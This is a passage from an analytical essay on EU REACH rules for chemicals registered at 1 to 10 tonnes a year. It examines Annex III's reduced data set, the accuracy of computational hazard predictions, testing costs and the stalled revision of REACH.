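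The Commission set no end date for the reduced data set, although it let other advantages of phase-in status, such as the validity of pre-registrations, lapse at the end of 2019. A company registering an old substance for the first time also appears to qualify. The preamble mentions companies that join or update an existing registration, but Article 2 does not limit the reduced data set to them, and ECHA's 2021 guidance offers it for phase-in substances in general.

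A substance that isn't listed in EINECS can still qualify as phase-in if a company has documents showing either that it made the substance in what is now the EU after May 1992 without marketing it there, or that the substance is a "no-longer polymer", which an older law treated as a polymer but REACH doesn't. All three routes depend on events before REACH entered into force in June 2007, so no new substances can become eligible.

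The Commission's appeal to equal treatment of early and late registrants is only partly convincing. The same preamble names equality between companies with phase-in and non-phase-in substances as an aim, and keeping the relief works against that. Suppose two companies each start making 3 tonnes a year of a glue ingredient in 2026, and neither can find any sign of hazard. One ingredient is in EINECS, and the other dates from 2015. The first company has to submit only physicochemical data, while the second has to submit the full data set, although nobody has any more reason to suspect the newer substance. This difference helped work through a backlog during the transition, but as a permanent rule it makes old, poorly studied substances cheaper to register than new ones.

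### The hazard classes added in 2023

The European Commission's 2023 delegated regulation added new hazards to CLP:

- Endocrine disruptors alter the hormone system and cause harm as a result. There are separate classes for effects on human health and on the environment, each with a category for known or presumed disruptors and another for suspected ones.
- PMT substances are persistent, mobile and toxic, and vPvM substances are very persistent and very mobile. They bind weakly to soil, spread through the water cycle and can get past the treatment of drinking water.
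- PBT and vPvB substances, which REACH already covered, became a CLP hazard class as well.

The regulation amends CLP but not the text of Annex III, so whether it widens the hazard-and-use test depends on how Annex III refers to CLP. The wording strongly suggests that it does. The test covers "any health or environmental hazard classes" under CLP, without listing them or giving a date. The original version, reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Annex III*, was just as open, referring to any health or environmental endpoint under the older Directive 67/548/EEC. By contrast, Article 14(4) of REACH, which determines when a chemical safety assessment must include exposure, identifies the relevant CLP classes by number in EUR-Lex's 2017 text. That list does not include class 3.11, endocrine disruption for human health. The lack of such a list in Annex III suggests that lawmakers did not want to limit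 the test to a fixed set of hazards.

On this reading, a phase-in substance with dispersive uses now requires the full data set if evidence suggests that it is likely to be a PMT or vPvM substance or an endocrine disruptor, even a suspected one. Companies have had to apply the criteria for endocrine disruption in humans since May 2025, or since November 2026 for substances already on the market before May 2025. Listing PBT and vPvB substances changes nothing in practice, because they already meet the severe-hazard test whatever their use.

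The new classes may bring more substances under the test for mobility than for endocrine disruption. To classify a substance as an endocrine disruptor, even in the suspected category, a company needs evidence of hormonal activity, evidence of harm in a living organism and a plausible link between them. A model that predicts only that a molecule binds to a hormone receptor addresses only the first. Mobility is easier to screen for because the criterion relies mainly on one number, which describes how strongly a substance binds to organic matter in soil. vPvM status also requires no evidence of toxicity.

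The new classes also fit badly into Annex III. The Commission describes exposure to PMT and vPvM substances as difficult to reverse and its long-term effects as unpredictable, and it describes PBT and vPvB substances in almost the same words. But a likely PBT substance requires the full data set even if it is used only in a sealed reactor, while a likely PMT substance requires it only if it has dispersive uses. To treat them alike, the Commission would have to amend the severe-hazard test.

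## Predicting hazard without new tests

Under Annex III, a company judges whether its substance is likely to be hazardous before anyone runs the tests that would settle the question. The company can look at existing classifications, old test results, data on similar substances, structural alerts and statistical (Q)SAR models. Classifications and test results are the best evidence, but many old substances have neither, so the judgement depends on their chemical structure.

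### Classifications and old tests

Hazard prediction is unnecessary where the EU has adopted a harmonised classification. According to the Danish EPA's *The Advisory list for self-classification of dangerous substances* (2010), the EU had done so for about 7,000 substances by 2010, which left about 93,000 of the 100,204 substances in EINECS without one. Suppliers classify these other substances themselves and notify ECHA. Their notifications are weaker evidence than a harmonised classification, because two suppliers can classify the same substance differently, and a supplier that reports no hazard may just have no data.

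Existing test results are also incomplete. The Danish EPA found lethal-dose results in rats or mice for about 15% of the chemicals it screened. In *Applicability of In Silico New Approach Methods for the Risk Assessment*, Pradeep, Seifert and colleagues (2025) searched the public REACH data and found reliable studies of genotoxicity (damage to genetic material) for only 73 of 180 tattoo ink ingredients. Studies of the same substance also sometimes disagree. For about 15% of the ingredients the team checked, no more than 70% of the studies gave the same result.

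### Similar substances and structural alerts

Read-across means using test results on one substance to judge a similar one. Safrole, estragole and methyleugenol are plant compounds with the same short carbon side chain on a benzene ring. Liver enzymes can convert that side chain into a form that binds to DNA. Safrole causes liver cancer in rodents, and *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics* uses the evidence on safrole to judge the other two.

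The difficulty is deciding which tested substances are similar enough to the untested one. In *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*, a panel of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) considered the flame retardant TDBP-TAZTO. Three models predicted that it would cause mutations and one predicted that it wouldn't. The panel set aside the positive predictions because it judged the tested substances they were based on too unlike TDBP-TAZTO.

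A structural alert is a fragment of a molecule that chemists associate with a particular kind of harm. Aromatic amines, which many dye makers use, are a well-studied example. They have a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens attached directly to a benzene-type ring. Enzymes in the body add oxygen to the nitrogen, and other enzymes then attach a group that breaks away easily. When that group breaks away, the nitrogen becomes highly reactive and can bond to DNA. A cell that copies the damaged DNA may make a copying error, or mutation.

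Structural alert software flags a substance if its structure contains a fragment linked to genotoxicity. It doesn't simulate how the substance causes damage. Pradeep and colleagues gave the highest priority for further assessment to four tattoo ink ingredients, all aromatic amines, including 2,4-diaminotoluene and 1,4-benzenediamine. None had usable genotoxicity results in the REACH data, but structural alerts and a statistical model both flagged them.

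Alerts can be wrong in either direction. The rest of the molecule may prevent the reaction that an alert predicts, so rule-writers add exceptions. For example, a sulfonic acid group on the same ring usually makes an aromatic amine much less of a concern. A substance with no alerts may still be toxic through a mechanism that no rule covers.

### Statistical models

To build a statistical (Q)SAR model, developers collect chemicals with known test results and describe each structure with numbers that represent features such as its fragments and how its atoms connect. They then train an algorithm to find patterns that separate the toxic chemicals from the rest. One simple algorithm finds the tested chemicals most similar to a new one and predicts the result that most of them had, which amounts to automated read-across.

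Any such model has an applicability domain, the range of chemicals similar enough to its training data for its predictions to be reliable. When Danish EPA researchers applied such models to EINECS, they first dropped inorganic substances, mixtures and substances of unknown or variable composition, because most models need a single defined organic structure. That left 49,292 substances, about half the inventory. Between 27% and 58% of these fell outside the domains of the individual toxicity models, depending on the property.

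Models also predict biological effects, not legal categories. The Danish researchers didn't think their models could distinguish known or presumed carcinogens from suspected ones, so they put every predicted carcinogen in the lowest category, category 2. This is a problem for Annex III, which treats the two groups differently. ECHA's low threshold for what counts as an indication avoids the problem in practice, but it probably brings in some substances that would turn out to belong in category 2.

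REACH is stricter about predictions that replace a test than about predictions that trigger one. Under Annex XI, a company can submit a (Q)SAR result instead of a test only if the model is scientifically valid, the substance falls within the model's applicability domain, the result is adequate for classification or risk assessment, and the company documents the method. Annex III sets none of these conditions, so a prediction that fails them can still trigger a test. This is reasonable because the test will then check the prediction.

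### From the Danish list to ECHA's inventory

In 2001, before REACH existed, the Danish EPA published a list of 20,624 substances with predicted hazard classifications, as advice for companies that had to classify substances without data. The 2010 edition had 34,292. The researchers combined several models for most properties. For instance, a substance counted as a probable mutagen if at least two of five models gave positive predictions, unless test results were available.

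About 70% of the substances that the Danish researchers screened ended up on the list. Severe hazards account for a small part of that. The researchers predicted that 5,742 substances were mutagens, 4,036 would harm the unborn child and 3,726 were carcinogens, with some substances in more than one group. They predicted that 15,225 were at least harmful if swallowed. Annex III's hazard-and-use test refers to "any health or environmental hazard", which covers a large share of ordinary industrial chemicals.

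ECHA built its own inventory for the 2018 registration deadline. According to ECHA's strategy paper, the inventory would combine harmonised classifications, public databases of test results and predictions from public (Q)SAR tools, including the alerts in the OECD QSAR Toolbox, a free program for filling gaps in toxicity data. For the predictions and test data, ECHA focused on substances that companies had pre-registered but not yet registered. Pre-registration was a short, free notice that entitled companies to the later deadlines.

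ECHA expected its Annex III inventory to have about 70,000 entries. The version it published in May 2016 had 64,899, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *ECHA Publishes Annex III Inventory* (2016). Companies had pre-registered more than 140,000 substances, many as a precaution, so the inventory was a little under half as long as the pre-registration list.

An entry was only indicative. As in ECHA's scenarios, a company could rebut it in the dossier, and a missing entry was no clearance.

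ECHA took the inventory down in May 2023. It had made the inventory to help companies prepare for the 2018 deadline, according to its weekly bulletin of 10 May, which the British diagnostics trade association BIVDA (2023) reposted. Lisam's *List of Substances Not Benefitting from Reduced Information Requirements Removed* (2023) reports that ECHA removed it because the deadline had passed and new information or predictive methods might have emerged since. That month ECHA also deleted references to the inventory from its manual *How to prepare registration and PPORD dossiers* (2023).

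The legal test stayed the same, but companies can no longer look a substance up in the inventory on ECHA's website, which was the first step in ECHA's 2017 advice for those without full data. A small importer now has to collect the classifications, test results and predictions itself. Withdrawing a seven-year-old list is defensible, since companies relying on outdated information could run unnecessary tests or wrongly assume that an unlisted substance raised no concern, but updating the list would have been more helpful.

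### How accurate the predictions are

The two most important measures here are sensitivity, the share of hazardous substances that a model flags, and specificity, the share of harmless ones that it clears. Their average, called balanced accuracy, is about 50% for random guessing.

Mutagenicity is among the hazards with the best data. Many models predict the result of the Ames test, which uses bacteria that can't make a nutrient they need. A laboratory exposes the bacteria to a chemical, then counts the colonies in which a mutation has restored the ability to make the nutrient. Between 2014 and 2017, Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences asked developers to predict unpublished Ames results for 12,140 chemicals. In the last round, the average tool had a sensitivity of 57% (individual tools ranged from 32% to 68%) and a specificity of 80%, according to *An assessment of mutagenicity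 of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*. Only about 35% of the average tool's positive predictions were correct, largely because most of the chemicals were not mutagens.

That assessment also notes that the tools were about 80% accurate overall, close to the rate at which laboratories reproduce each other's Ames results. This comparison makes the tools look better than they are, because a tool that called every chemical harmless would have been right 85.5% of the time (Uesawa, 2024, *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*).

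A second challenge, from 2020 to 2022, used 1,589 new chemicals. The results were generally weaker, even though the organisers gave participants the earlier test results to train on. Participants in both challenges could skip chemicals, and models that skipped more tended to score better on the rest. Uesawa corrected for this across 109 models and estimated that the best one would reach a balanced accuracy of 77% if it had to predict every chemical.

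The tools did worse on the tattoo ink ingredients. Pradeep and colleagues compared nine models and sets of alerts with the REACH results for 73 substances, 21 of them genotoxic. Four of the nine show the range:

| Tool | Substances it could predict | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST, from the US Environmental Protection Agency | 47 | 58% | 69% |
| VEGA, counting a positive from any of its models | 58 | 68% | 13% |
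| Sarah Nexus, a commercial model | 59 | 72% | 59% |
| A set of DNA alerts in the OECD QSAR Toolbox | 67 | 20% | 91% |

The sample is small, and pigments are unusual molecules. The study also counted chromosome damage and mutations in mammalian cells, which an Ames model isn't designed to predict. Still, a company that must assess a substance under Annex III may well have an unusual molecule, and two respectable tools could give opposite predictions for it.

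Developers tend to report much better figures for their own models. *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains* reports 91% for both sensitivity and specificity on the developers' collection of 7,535 chemicals. High sensitivity is easier to achieve without high specificity. In *From QSAR to deep learning*, the free web tool ADMETlab 3.0 flagged 98% of the mutagens among 1,088 chemicals but correctly classed only 63% of the rest as non-mutagenic.

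Developers have less data for carcinogenicity because a rodent cancer study lasts for most of the animals' lifespan. *MolSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI-generated molecules, has 2,305 labelled molecules for carcinogenicity and 9,372 for mutagenicity. Over half the molecules in each set are toxic, a far higher share than in the Japanese challenges, so the share of a model's alarms that are correct on such data is a poor guide to how it would perform on ordinary chemicals.

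*Predicting PBT and CMR properties of substances of very high concern (SVHCs)* tested several carcinogenicity models. The most sensitive, Toxtree, had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 61%, and combining the models raised sensitivity to 91% at the same specificity. In a test on 100 chemicals, the commercial models that Denmark used correctly identified only 59% of the carcinogens but 98% of the non-carcinogens.

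The predictions are worst for reproductive toxicity, in which a chemical can interfere at any stage from the formation of sperm and eggs to the sexual maturity of the offspring. *Review of the state of science* (Weyrich, Joel and colleagues, 2022), which has several authors from the chemical company BASF, tested four widely used systems on 315 pesticides with known classifications. Up to 77% of the pesticides fell outside a model's domain. For the rest, balanced accuracy ranged from 48% to 66%, so the worst model did no better than chance. The Danish list had no models for fertility and would probably have missed the invented additive described earlier.

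More recent work hasn't clearly solved this. In *Multi-task deep learning models for mechanism-based prediction of developmental and reproductive toxicity*, Ahn, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained deep-learning models on 23 laboratory assays and checked the best one against 91 reference chemicals. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of toxic predictions that are correct, was 0.68. But 75 of the 91 chemicals were toxic, so calling all of them toxic would have scored 0.90 on the usual definition of F1. A small importer also may not be able to use published models. *Perspective on applicability of data-driven machine learning computational new approach methodologies* found that ten of thirteen publications on reproductive toxicity gave too little information for others to use their models.

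The standard tool for predicting persistence is BIOWIN, a group of models that estimate from a molecule's structure how readily microbes will break it down. *Assessing the Persistence and Mobility of Organic Substances to Protect Freshwater Resources* compared predictions with laboratory screening tests. The BIOWIN method that ECHA recommends identified only 34% of the substances that were potentially persistent in the tests, while a model that estimates half-lives identified 80%. The screening tests are strict, so some of the substances that BIOWIN missed may not be persistent. BIOWIN's sensitivity was 100% in the study of substances of very high concern, perhaps because many of the persistent ones were extreme cases that regulators had already recognised.

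### What the errors cost

Suppose regulators use a model to screen 10,000 substances, 500 (5%) of which are truly hazardous. The model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%, somewhat better than the average tool in the Japanese challenge.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Harmless | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,250 | 7,750 | 10,000 |

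Only 350 of the 2,250 flagged substances, about 16%, are hazardous, but the screen is still useful. A flagged substance is about eight times as likely to be hazardous as an unflagged one, and testing only the flagged substances finds 70% of the hazardous substances with less than a quarter of the tests needed to test them all.

Regulators could choose a more sensitive model. With a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 63%, roughly what ADMETlab achieved, misses would fall from 150 to 10 and false alarms would rise from 1,900 to 3,515. That is between 11 and 12 more false alarms for each additional hazard found.

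Screening for several hazards at once also adds false alarms. If three models each have a specificity of 80%, their errors are independent, and one positive is enough to flag a substance, 49% of harmless substances will be flagged. This may partly explain why the Danish list and ECHA's inventory were so long.

A false alarm under Annex III obliges the company to pay for the full data set, and possibly to test on animals, for a substance that turns out to be harmless, but it does not ban the product. By Malta's 2005 figures, the relief saves an average of €6,000 or more per substance, so 1,900 false alarms would cost companies over €11 million. Some companies would withdraw the product instead, as Malta had warned. When companies do pay, users and regulators get new test results.

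*Methodological Challenges in the Application of QSAR Models for Chemical Prioritization* argues that the share of correct alarms matters as much as sensitivity when scientists use models to choose chemicals for study. This is true for a laboratory with a fixed budget, where every false alarm is studied in place of a real hazard. The share matters less under Annex III, because each company pays to test its own substance and a false alarm for one company doesn't stop another from testing.

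When a prediction misses a hazard, the company pays nothing at first, but workers and customers keep using the substance without knowing about the hazard. The mistake may last for years, until evidence of the hazard appears or the company's volume reaches 10 tonnes a year. Because a false alarm costs one company a limited sum, while a miss can injure people who had no say, regulators should accept many false alarms from a trigger that only requires data.

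Annex III is less cautious about substances that the models can't assess. If 40% of the 10,000 substances fell outside the model's domain, and these were as likely to be hazardous as the rest, the model would find only 210 of the 500 hazardous substances and miss 290, nearly twice as many as before. The Danish EPA warned companies not to read a missing prediction as a sign of safety. EFSA's panel goes further in *Updated Scientific Opinion on the risks for animal and human health*, requiring a negative Ames prediction to be more reliable than a positive one because ruling out every way of causing mutations takes more confidence. Under Annex III, by contrast, a lack of predictions benefits the company, as the lack of evidence did for the glue ingredient.

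Even the 350 correct alarms wouldn't all lead to confirmed hazards. The full data set includes an Ames test, which checks a predicted mutagen fairly directly. But it includes no study of cancer or fertility, so a company could submit the full set without learning that its substance causes either kind of harm.

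## What the full data set contains and what it leaves out

Every registrant must supply physicochemical data. A company that meets either Annex III test must also supply eight studies, five on toxicity to people and three on the environment.

| Study | How it works | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Skin corrosion or irritation | The laboratory applies the substance to reconstructed human skin and measures how many cells survive | Whether it burns or inflames skin |
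| Eye damage or irritation | The laboratory does the same with eye tissue or cells | Whether it injures the eye |
| Skin sensitisation | Chemical and cell tests check for binding to proteins and activation of immune cells, with a mouse test if these are not enough | Whether it can cause a skin allergy |
| Gene mutation in bacteria | The Ames test | Whether it causes mutations in bacterial DNA |
| Acute toxicity | Rats swallow a single dose | Roughly how large a dose kills |
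| Short-term toxicity to invertebrates | Water fleas spend 48 hours in solutions of different strengths | What concentration stops them swimming |
| Growth inhibition in algae | Algae grow in similar solutions for about three days | What concentration slows their growth |
| Ready biodegradability | Microbes have 28 days to break the substance down | Whether it degrades quickly |

Only the acute toxicity study, and sometimes the sensitisation study, needs vertebrate animals. A company can skip some of the listed studies. For example, it needn't dose rats with a substance it already knows corrodes skin.

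Laboratory work costs far more than paperwork. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) puts a written summary at €100 for most of these studies and €250 for the Ames test. Malta estimated in 2005 that relief would save €6,000 to €7,500 per substance, which gives a rough idea of laboratory costs. That figure is probably too low for a company that starts with no data, because it averages the saving over every substance in the band, including those that would still have needed tests, and because it predates the addition of three tests to the list later that year.

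These studies suit the milder hazards in Annex III. For example, if customers complain of red skin, a skin irritation study addresses the complaint directly. The studies are poorly suited to the severe hazards, because none of them measures cancer, fertility or harm to the unborn child, and only the Ames test checks for mutations.

### A suspected mutagen

Suppose a company imports 5 tonnes a year of an old dye ingredient, an untested aromatic amine. Structural alerts and a statistical model both predict that it is a category 1B mutagen, so the company commissions an Ames test. The laboratory runs the test with and without liver enzyme extract, because bacteria may lack the enzymes that turn aromatic amines into their reactive form.

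A negative result weakens the suspicion but doesn't eliminate it. The substance could still break chromosomes in human cells, which a bacterial test isn't designed to detect. Tests in mammalian cells become a standard requirement only at 10 tonnes, so below that volume the company can normally stop after the bacterial test.

A positive Ames test can bring in tests from higher tonnage bands, although Annex III itself requires nothing beyond Annex VII. Annex VII used to require registrants only to consider further mutagenicity studies, but a 2022 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, clarified what they must do. The draft held by the Council of the European Union applies the new rule to a positive result "which gives rise to concern". The registrant must then run a mammalian-cell test from Annex VIII, even at 5 tonnes. A positive result can also lead to an animal study, which the registrant must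 propose to ECHA before starting.

The animal study matters because a positive Ames test can't by itself establish the classification the model predicted. Under CLP, category 1B for mutagens normally requires evidence from living mammals, including some evidence that the substance can affect eggs or sperm. For this dye ingredient, the full data set is a reasonable first step towards deciding whether the predicted classification applies.

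The Ames test is a weaker first step for a suspected carcinogen. Many carcinogens damage DNA, so a positive result would support the suspicion. Others cause cancer in different ways, such as by disturbing hormones or repeatedly injuring tissue, and a negative result does little to rule those out.

### A suspected reproductive toxicant

The hypothetical additive described earlier damages fertility, and its importer brings in 4 tonnes a year. A model predicts that it belongs in category 1B for reproductive toxicity, so the importer commissions all eight studies. Suppose every result is reassuring. The additive doesn't irritate skin or cause mutations, a large single dose doesn't kill rats, and microbes break it down within weeks.

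None of these data show whether the substance affects fertility. Rats that survive one dose might still become infertile after weeks of smaller doses, but the acute study is too short to show this and doesn't include mating. The importer has paid for a complete registration that neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. No result could have triggered a fertility study either, because Annex VII has a follow-up rule for mutagens but none for reproductive toxicants.

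A screening test for reproductive toxicity becomes a standard requirement at 10 tonnes. Nassauer and Sacconi estimated in 2005 that the test costs about €50,000, and an importer might well withdraw a 4-tonne product rather than pay that. The test also uses many more animals than the Annex VII tests do. These are serious reasons for leaving it out of a requirement that applies to thousands of substances, but they are less persuasive for the much smaller number with a specific prediction of reproductive harm.

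Authorities can sometimes get the missing data through substance evaluation, in which a member state examines a substance that may pose a risk and ECHA can require studies beyond the standard list. But authorities must first select the additive, using criteria that include tonnage as well as hazard and exposure. They are unlikely to choose a 4-tonne substance whose dossier shows no apparent hazard.

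### Suspected PBT and vPvB substances

Two items in Annex VII help show whether a substance persists in the environment and builds up in living tissue. The ready biodegradability test screens for persistence. The other test measures how much more readily the substance dissolves in octanol, a fatty solvent, than in water, since substances that dissolve readily in fat tend to accumulate in animals. Even the reduced data set normally includes the octanol measurement, because it is part of the physicochemical information, so of these two items the trigger adds only the biodegradability test.

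This test is much better at ruling out persistence than at confirming it. If microbes break the substance down quickly, it isn't persistent and can't be a PBT or a vPvB. If they don't, it may still degrade under natural conditions, and the registrant would need a more realistic study to find out. The European Commission estimates that such a study costs about €21,000 for surface water, €55,000 for sediment and €61,000 for soil. A study of accumulation in fish costs about €62,000.

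The Commission's consultants assumed, following ECHA's 2016 screening for Annex III, that 2.7% of substances would be potential PBTs or vPvBs. They also used an older estimate that only about 20% of potential PBTs are real ones. Together the figures imply about one real case in 185 substances, so a cheap test that can clear many of the others is useful.

A company below 10 tonnes has no duty to follow up a screening result that suggests its substance is a PBT or vPvB, because the formal PBT assessment is part of the chemical safety assessment, which starts at 10 tonnes. Above that threshold, a registrant with such a result must generate better data, treat the substance as a PBT or vPvB under suitable controls, or withdraw it. A company at 5 tonnes may therefore have to submit the full data set because its substance is a likely PBT, without having to assess whether it is one.

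### No safety report, even for a known carcinogen

The 10-tonne threshold for chemical safety reports applies no matter how strong the evidence of hazard is. A company that imports 9 tonnes a year of a proven carcinogen must register it, classify it, and give business customers a safety data sheet with general advice. REACH does not require the company to estimate how much its customers' workers will inhale, or to specify the ventilation or closed equipment each use needs.

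Separately from REACH, the EU directive on carcinogens and mutagens at work requires employers to replace these substances if they can, use them in a closed system if they can't, and otherwise keep exposure as low as possible. Each employer has to work out how to do this from the general safety data sheet. The Commission points out that employers may choose different safeguards for the same substance, some of them inadequate. A chemical safety report would shift much of this work to the manufacturer or importer, who usually knows the substance better.

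Article 138(1) required the Commission to consider, by June 2014, whether to extend the safety report requirement to low-volume CMRs in categories 1A and 1B. The Commission published its answer in October 2020. Its consultants had carried out studies in 2014 and 2017, but they had to simulate the registrations because most low-volume substances weren't due for registration until 2018. A third study used the actual registrations.

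| CMRs registered at 1 to 10 tonnes | Total | Carcinogens | Mutagens | Toxic to reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also registered at higher tonnages | 209 | 125 | 37 | 116 |
| Registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes | 85 | 38 | 8 | 51 |
| All | 294 | 163 | 45 | 167 |

The hazard columns add up to more than the totals because some substances have several classifications. Larger registrants had already written safety reports for the 209, although these reports might not cover every use by the smaller registrants' customers. REACH did not require anyone to write a report for the 85. Eleven of them had gone through a comparable assessment under the older law on new substances, which left 74 without one.

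### What the reports would cost

The European Commission estimated that reports for all 294 substances would cost about €5 million, or just under €17,000 per substance. Manufacturers and importers would pay €3.2 million of this. Their customers would pay the rest, mainly to cover the cost of supplying information about how they use the substances. The largest item was assessing exposure, at about €11,500 for a substance registered only in the lowest band.

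The cost to most of the 929 affected companies would be small. Half would pay less than about €1,050 across all their CMRs, and 95% would pay less than €12,000. Large companies made up 82% of the group, although the 2005 negotiations had mostly treated low-volume chemicals as a small-firm concern. The Commission couldn't estimate how many companies would withdraw a substance rather than pay, but it thought withdrawal most likely where one registrant had to bear the whole cost.

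On the benefit side, the Commission first compared the €5 million with the work that safety reports would save customers. The total comes to €1,261 for each of the 3,952 customers who would have to contribute to new assessments. The Commission estimated that a customer without a report spends at least €1,500 on its own assessment of a substance, so the reports would pay for themselves.

That conclusion depends on how much of the customer's work a report can replace. If that work costs €1,500, the report has to save 84% of it to break even, which seems optimistic because employers must still check conditions in their own workplaces. If it costs €2,500, the Commission's middle estimate, saving about half is enough. The economic case is plausible, but less secure than comparing €1,261 with €1,500 makes it look.

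Using standard values of €410,000 for a case of cancer and an average of €4.25 million for a premature death, the Commission also calculated that preventing 13 cancers or two deaths would cover the cost of the reports. This is a low threshold for a measure covering 163 carcinogens, but the Commission did not estimate how many cases the reports would prevent, and it treated the calculation only as supporting evidence.

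It concluded that the extension seemed justified and affordable, and called it "highly recommendable".

The extension covered substances that meet the criteria for CMR classification, so it would not have covered the invented additive while its toxicity was only a prediction. It also would not have required new toxicity tests. A registrant without the data to calculate a no-effect level would treat the substance in the report as having no safe level and aim to eliminate exposure.

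The Commission expected this to apply to the vast majority of CMRs. That is toxicologically doubtful, because 127 of the 294 were toxic to reproduction but neither carcinogenic nor mutagenic, and toxicologists usually assume that such substances have a safe level. But it works well as a precaution. If someone confirmed the additive's classification, its importer could recommend closed equipment without first paying for the study needed to calculate the ratio of 8.

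### The stalled revision

The extension requires an amendment to Article 14, so Parliament and the Council would both have to adopt a legislative proposal. The full revision of REACH would have been the obvious place to make the change. The Commission produced a first draft in September 2025, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected it that month, the National Law Review reports. In October, Roswall told environment ministers that there was no timeline for a new version, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*.

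Commissioner Roswall's stated reason for abandoning the revision in April 2026 was that the industry faces high energy costs and Asian competition (AFP, *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules*, The Daily Tribune). Chemical industry associations supported the decision. Campaigners had complained about lobbying, citing 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society (Food Packaging Forum, *REACH reform suspended*, 2026).

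After the decision, the Commission could still add a reproductive screening test to Annex VII through its power to amend the annexes, and the National Law Review lists higher data requirements for low tonnages among the changes that remain possible. The Commission can't use that power to change Article 14, which would have to be amended to require safety reports for low-volume CMRs. A review favoured that requirement, but as of late 2026 there is no legislative proposal for it.

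Extra tests also look unlikely. Roswall has described the planned annex changes as simplification and modernisation, and has urged Parliament to focus on reducing administrative burden.

### Where REACH acts on confirmed hazards

Two parts of REACH have no tonnage floor. Under authorisation, the Commission can list category 1A and 1B CMRs, PBTs, vPvBs and substances of equivalent concern in Annex XIV. After a set date, nobody may use a listed substance without permission for that use, though some uses, such as intermediates, are exempt. Under restriction, the Commission can ban or limit a substance through Annex XVII, as it did for lead in fishing tackle on 12 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission restricts lead in fishing weights and lures* (2026). Annex XVII also bans companies from selling listed category 1A and 1B CMRs to the public, either pure or in mixtures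 above set concentrations, but this ban doesn't cover finished articles. The Commission adds substances to the ban as the EU classifies them, and CIRS Group's *EU drafts update to REACH Annex XVII to further regulate CMR substances* describes a batch that was open for comment until February 2026. The fertility-damaging additive could join a later batch only after somebody produced the evidence for a harmonised classification, and its importer's full data set would not contain that evidence.

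## How often the reduced data set was used

Companies rarely used the reduced data set. ECHA's database held 9,520 substances registered at 1 to 10 tonnes a year at the end of 2019, and companies had submitted only physicochemical data for 256 of them. The European Commission published these figures in its 2020 review of safety reports for low-volume CMRs.

| Data submitted | Substances | Share |
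|---|---|---|
| Physicochemical only | 256 | 2.7% |
| Full data set, substance also registered above 10 tonnes | 3,520 | 37.0% |
| Full data set, substance registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes | 5,744 | 60.3% |
| Total | 9,520 | 100% |

The 2.7% understates how often companies used the relief when they could. For the 3,520 substances in the second row, larger registrants had to supply the full data set anyway. Excluding those substances leaves 6,000, and the 256 make up 4.3% of these, provided no company had also registered any of the 256 at a higher tonnage.

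Even 4.3% is too low, because the 6,000 include non-phase-in substances, which never qualify for the relief. The Commission doesn't say how many, but 11 of the 85 CMRs registered only in this band (13%) had been assessed under the older law on new substances. If the same proportion applied to all 6,000, about 5,200 would be phase-in substances and the share would rise to 4.9%. CMRs may not be typical, and substances introduced since REACH began would raise the share further. But even if half of the 6,000 were non-phase-in, it would reach only 8.5%.

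The figure of 256 may also omit some reduced dossiers, because the Commission didn't make clear how it counted a dossier with physicochemical data and one old skin test.

These figures don't measure how often suspected hazards triggered the full requirement. A company may have submitted the full data set because its substance met the Annex III criteria, because the substance was new, because it already had the results, or because it preferred testing to arguing that the criteria weren't met. The 5,744 full data sets in the third row therefore can't all be attributed to Annex III, and nobody has published how many resulted from it.

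### What people had expected

CORDIS reported a 2005 forecast that 17,500 fewer chemicals would need tests, which implied that the relief might cover up to seven in eight substances in the lowest band. The forecast and the 2019 count don't measure quite the same thing, because a substance that needs no new tests can still have a full data set made up of old results. But this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

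Forecasts of the total number of registrations were also too high. The final deadline for phase-in substances, 31 May 2018, covered volumes from 1 to 100 tonnes. ECHA expected up to 60,000 registrations for 25,000 substances. According to Chemical Industry Journal, this estimate was based on Commission calculations from 2007. An industry speaker quoted in ICIS's *Europe chems ready for May REACH deadline, questions over supply chains* (2018) described estimates based on 2003 figures and the results of the two earlier deadlines, and said, "To what extent this is really correct no one knows."

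| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations for the 2018 deadline | Up to 60,000 | 32,515 |
| Substances for the 2018 deadline | 25,000 | 10,708 |
| Registrations from small and medium-sized firms | 40% | 16% |
| Registrations over all three deadlines | 90,000 | 88,300 |
| Substances over all three deadlines | 30,000 | 21,550 |

ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) gives the 2018 outcomes, and ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as REACH passes final milestone* (2018) gives the totals for all three deadlines. Companies had submitted 33,363 dossiers by the 2018 deadline. By the end of August, ECHA had issued registration numbers for 32,515 and rejected about 1%, and was waiting for more information on the rest. Of the 10,708 substances, 7,462 were new to the register. ECHA's *General Report 2018* (2019) gives a lower figure for dossiers, 47% of the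 forecast, because it counts them by calendar year and some companies had registered early.

The Commission also paid for three studies of the lowest tonnage band before the deadline, which are summarised in its *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018). The first considered narrowing the Annex III exemption, and the third considered deleting the criteria altogether. RPA's *REACH Article 138 1-10 tonnes reviews*, a summary by the consultancy that did the work, describes how the third study simulated registrations and estimated how many hazardous substances each option would detect, how much disease and environmental damage it would avoid, and how much it would cost companies. All the options had a better ratio of benefits to costs than the existing rules, but the Commission still wanted to know whether small firms could afford them.

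Neither summary forecasts how many substances would have only reduced data. The 2019 count shows that both the costs and the benefits of deleting the criteria would be small. At Malta's estimate of €6,000 to €7,500 per substance, full data for all 256 substances would cost between €1.5 million and €1.9 million, and regulators would gain only 256 more data sets.

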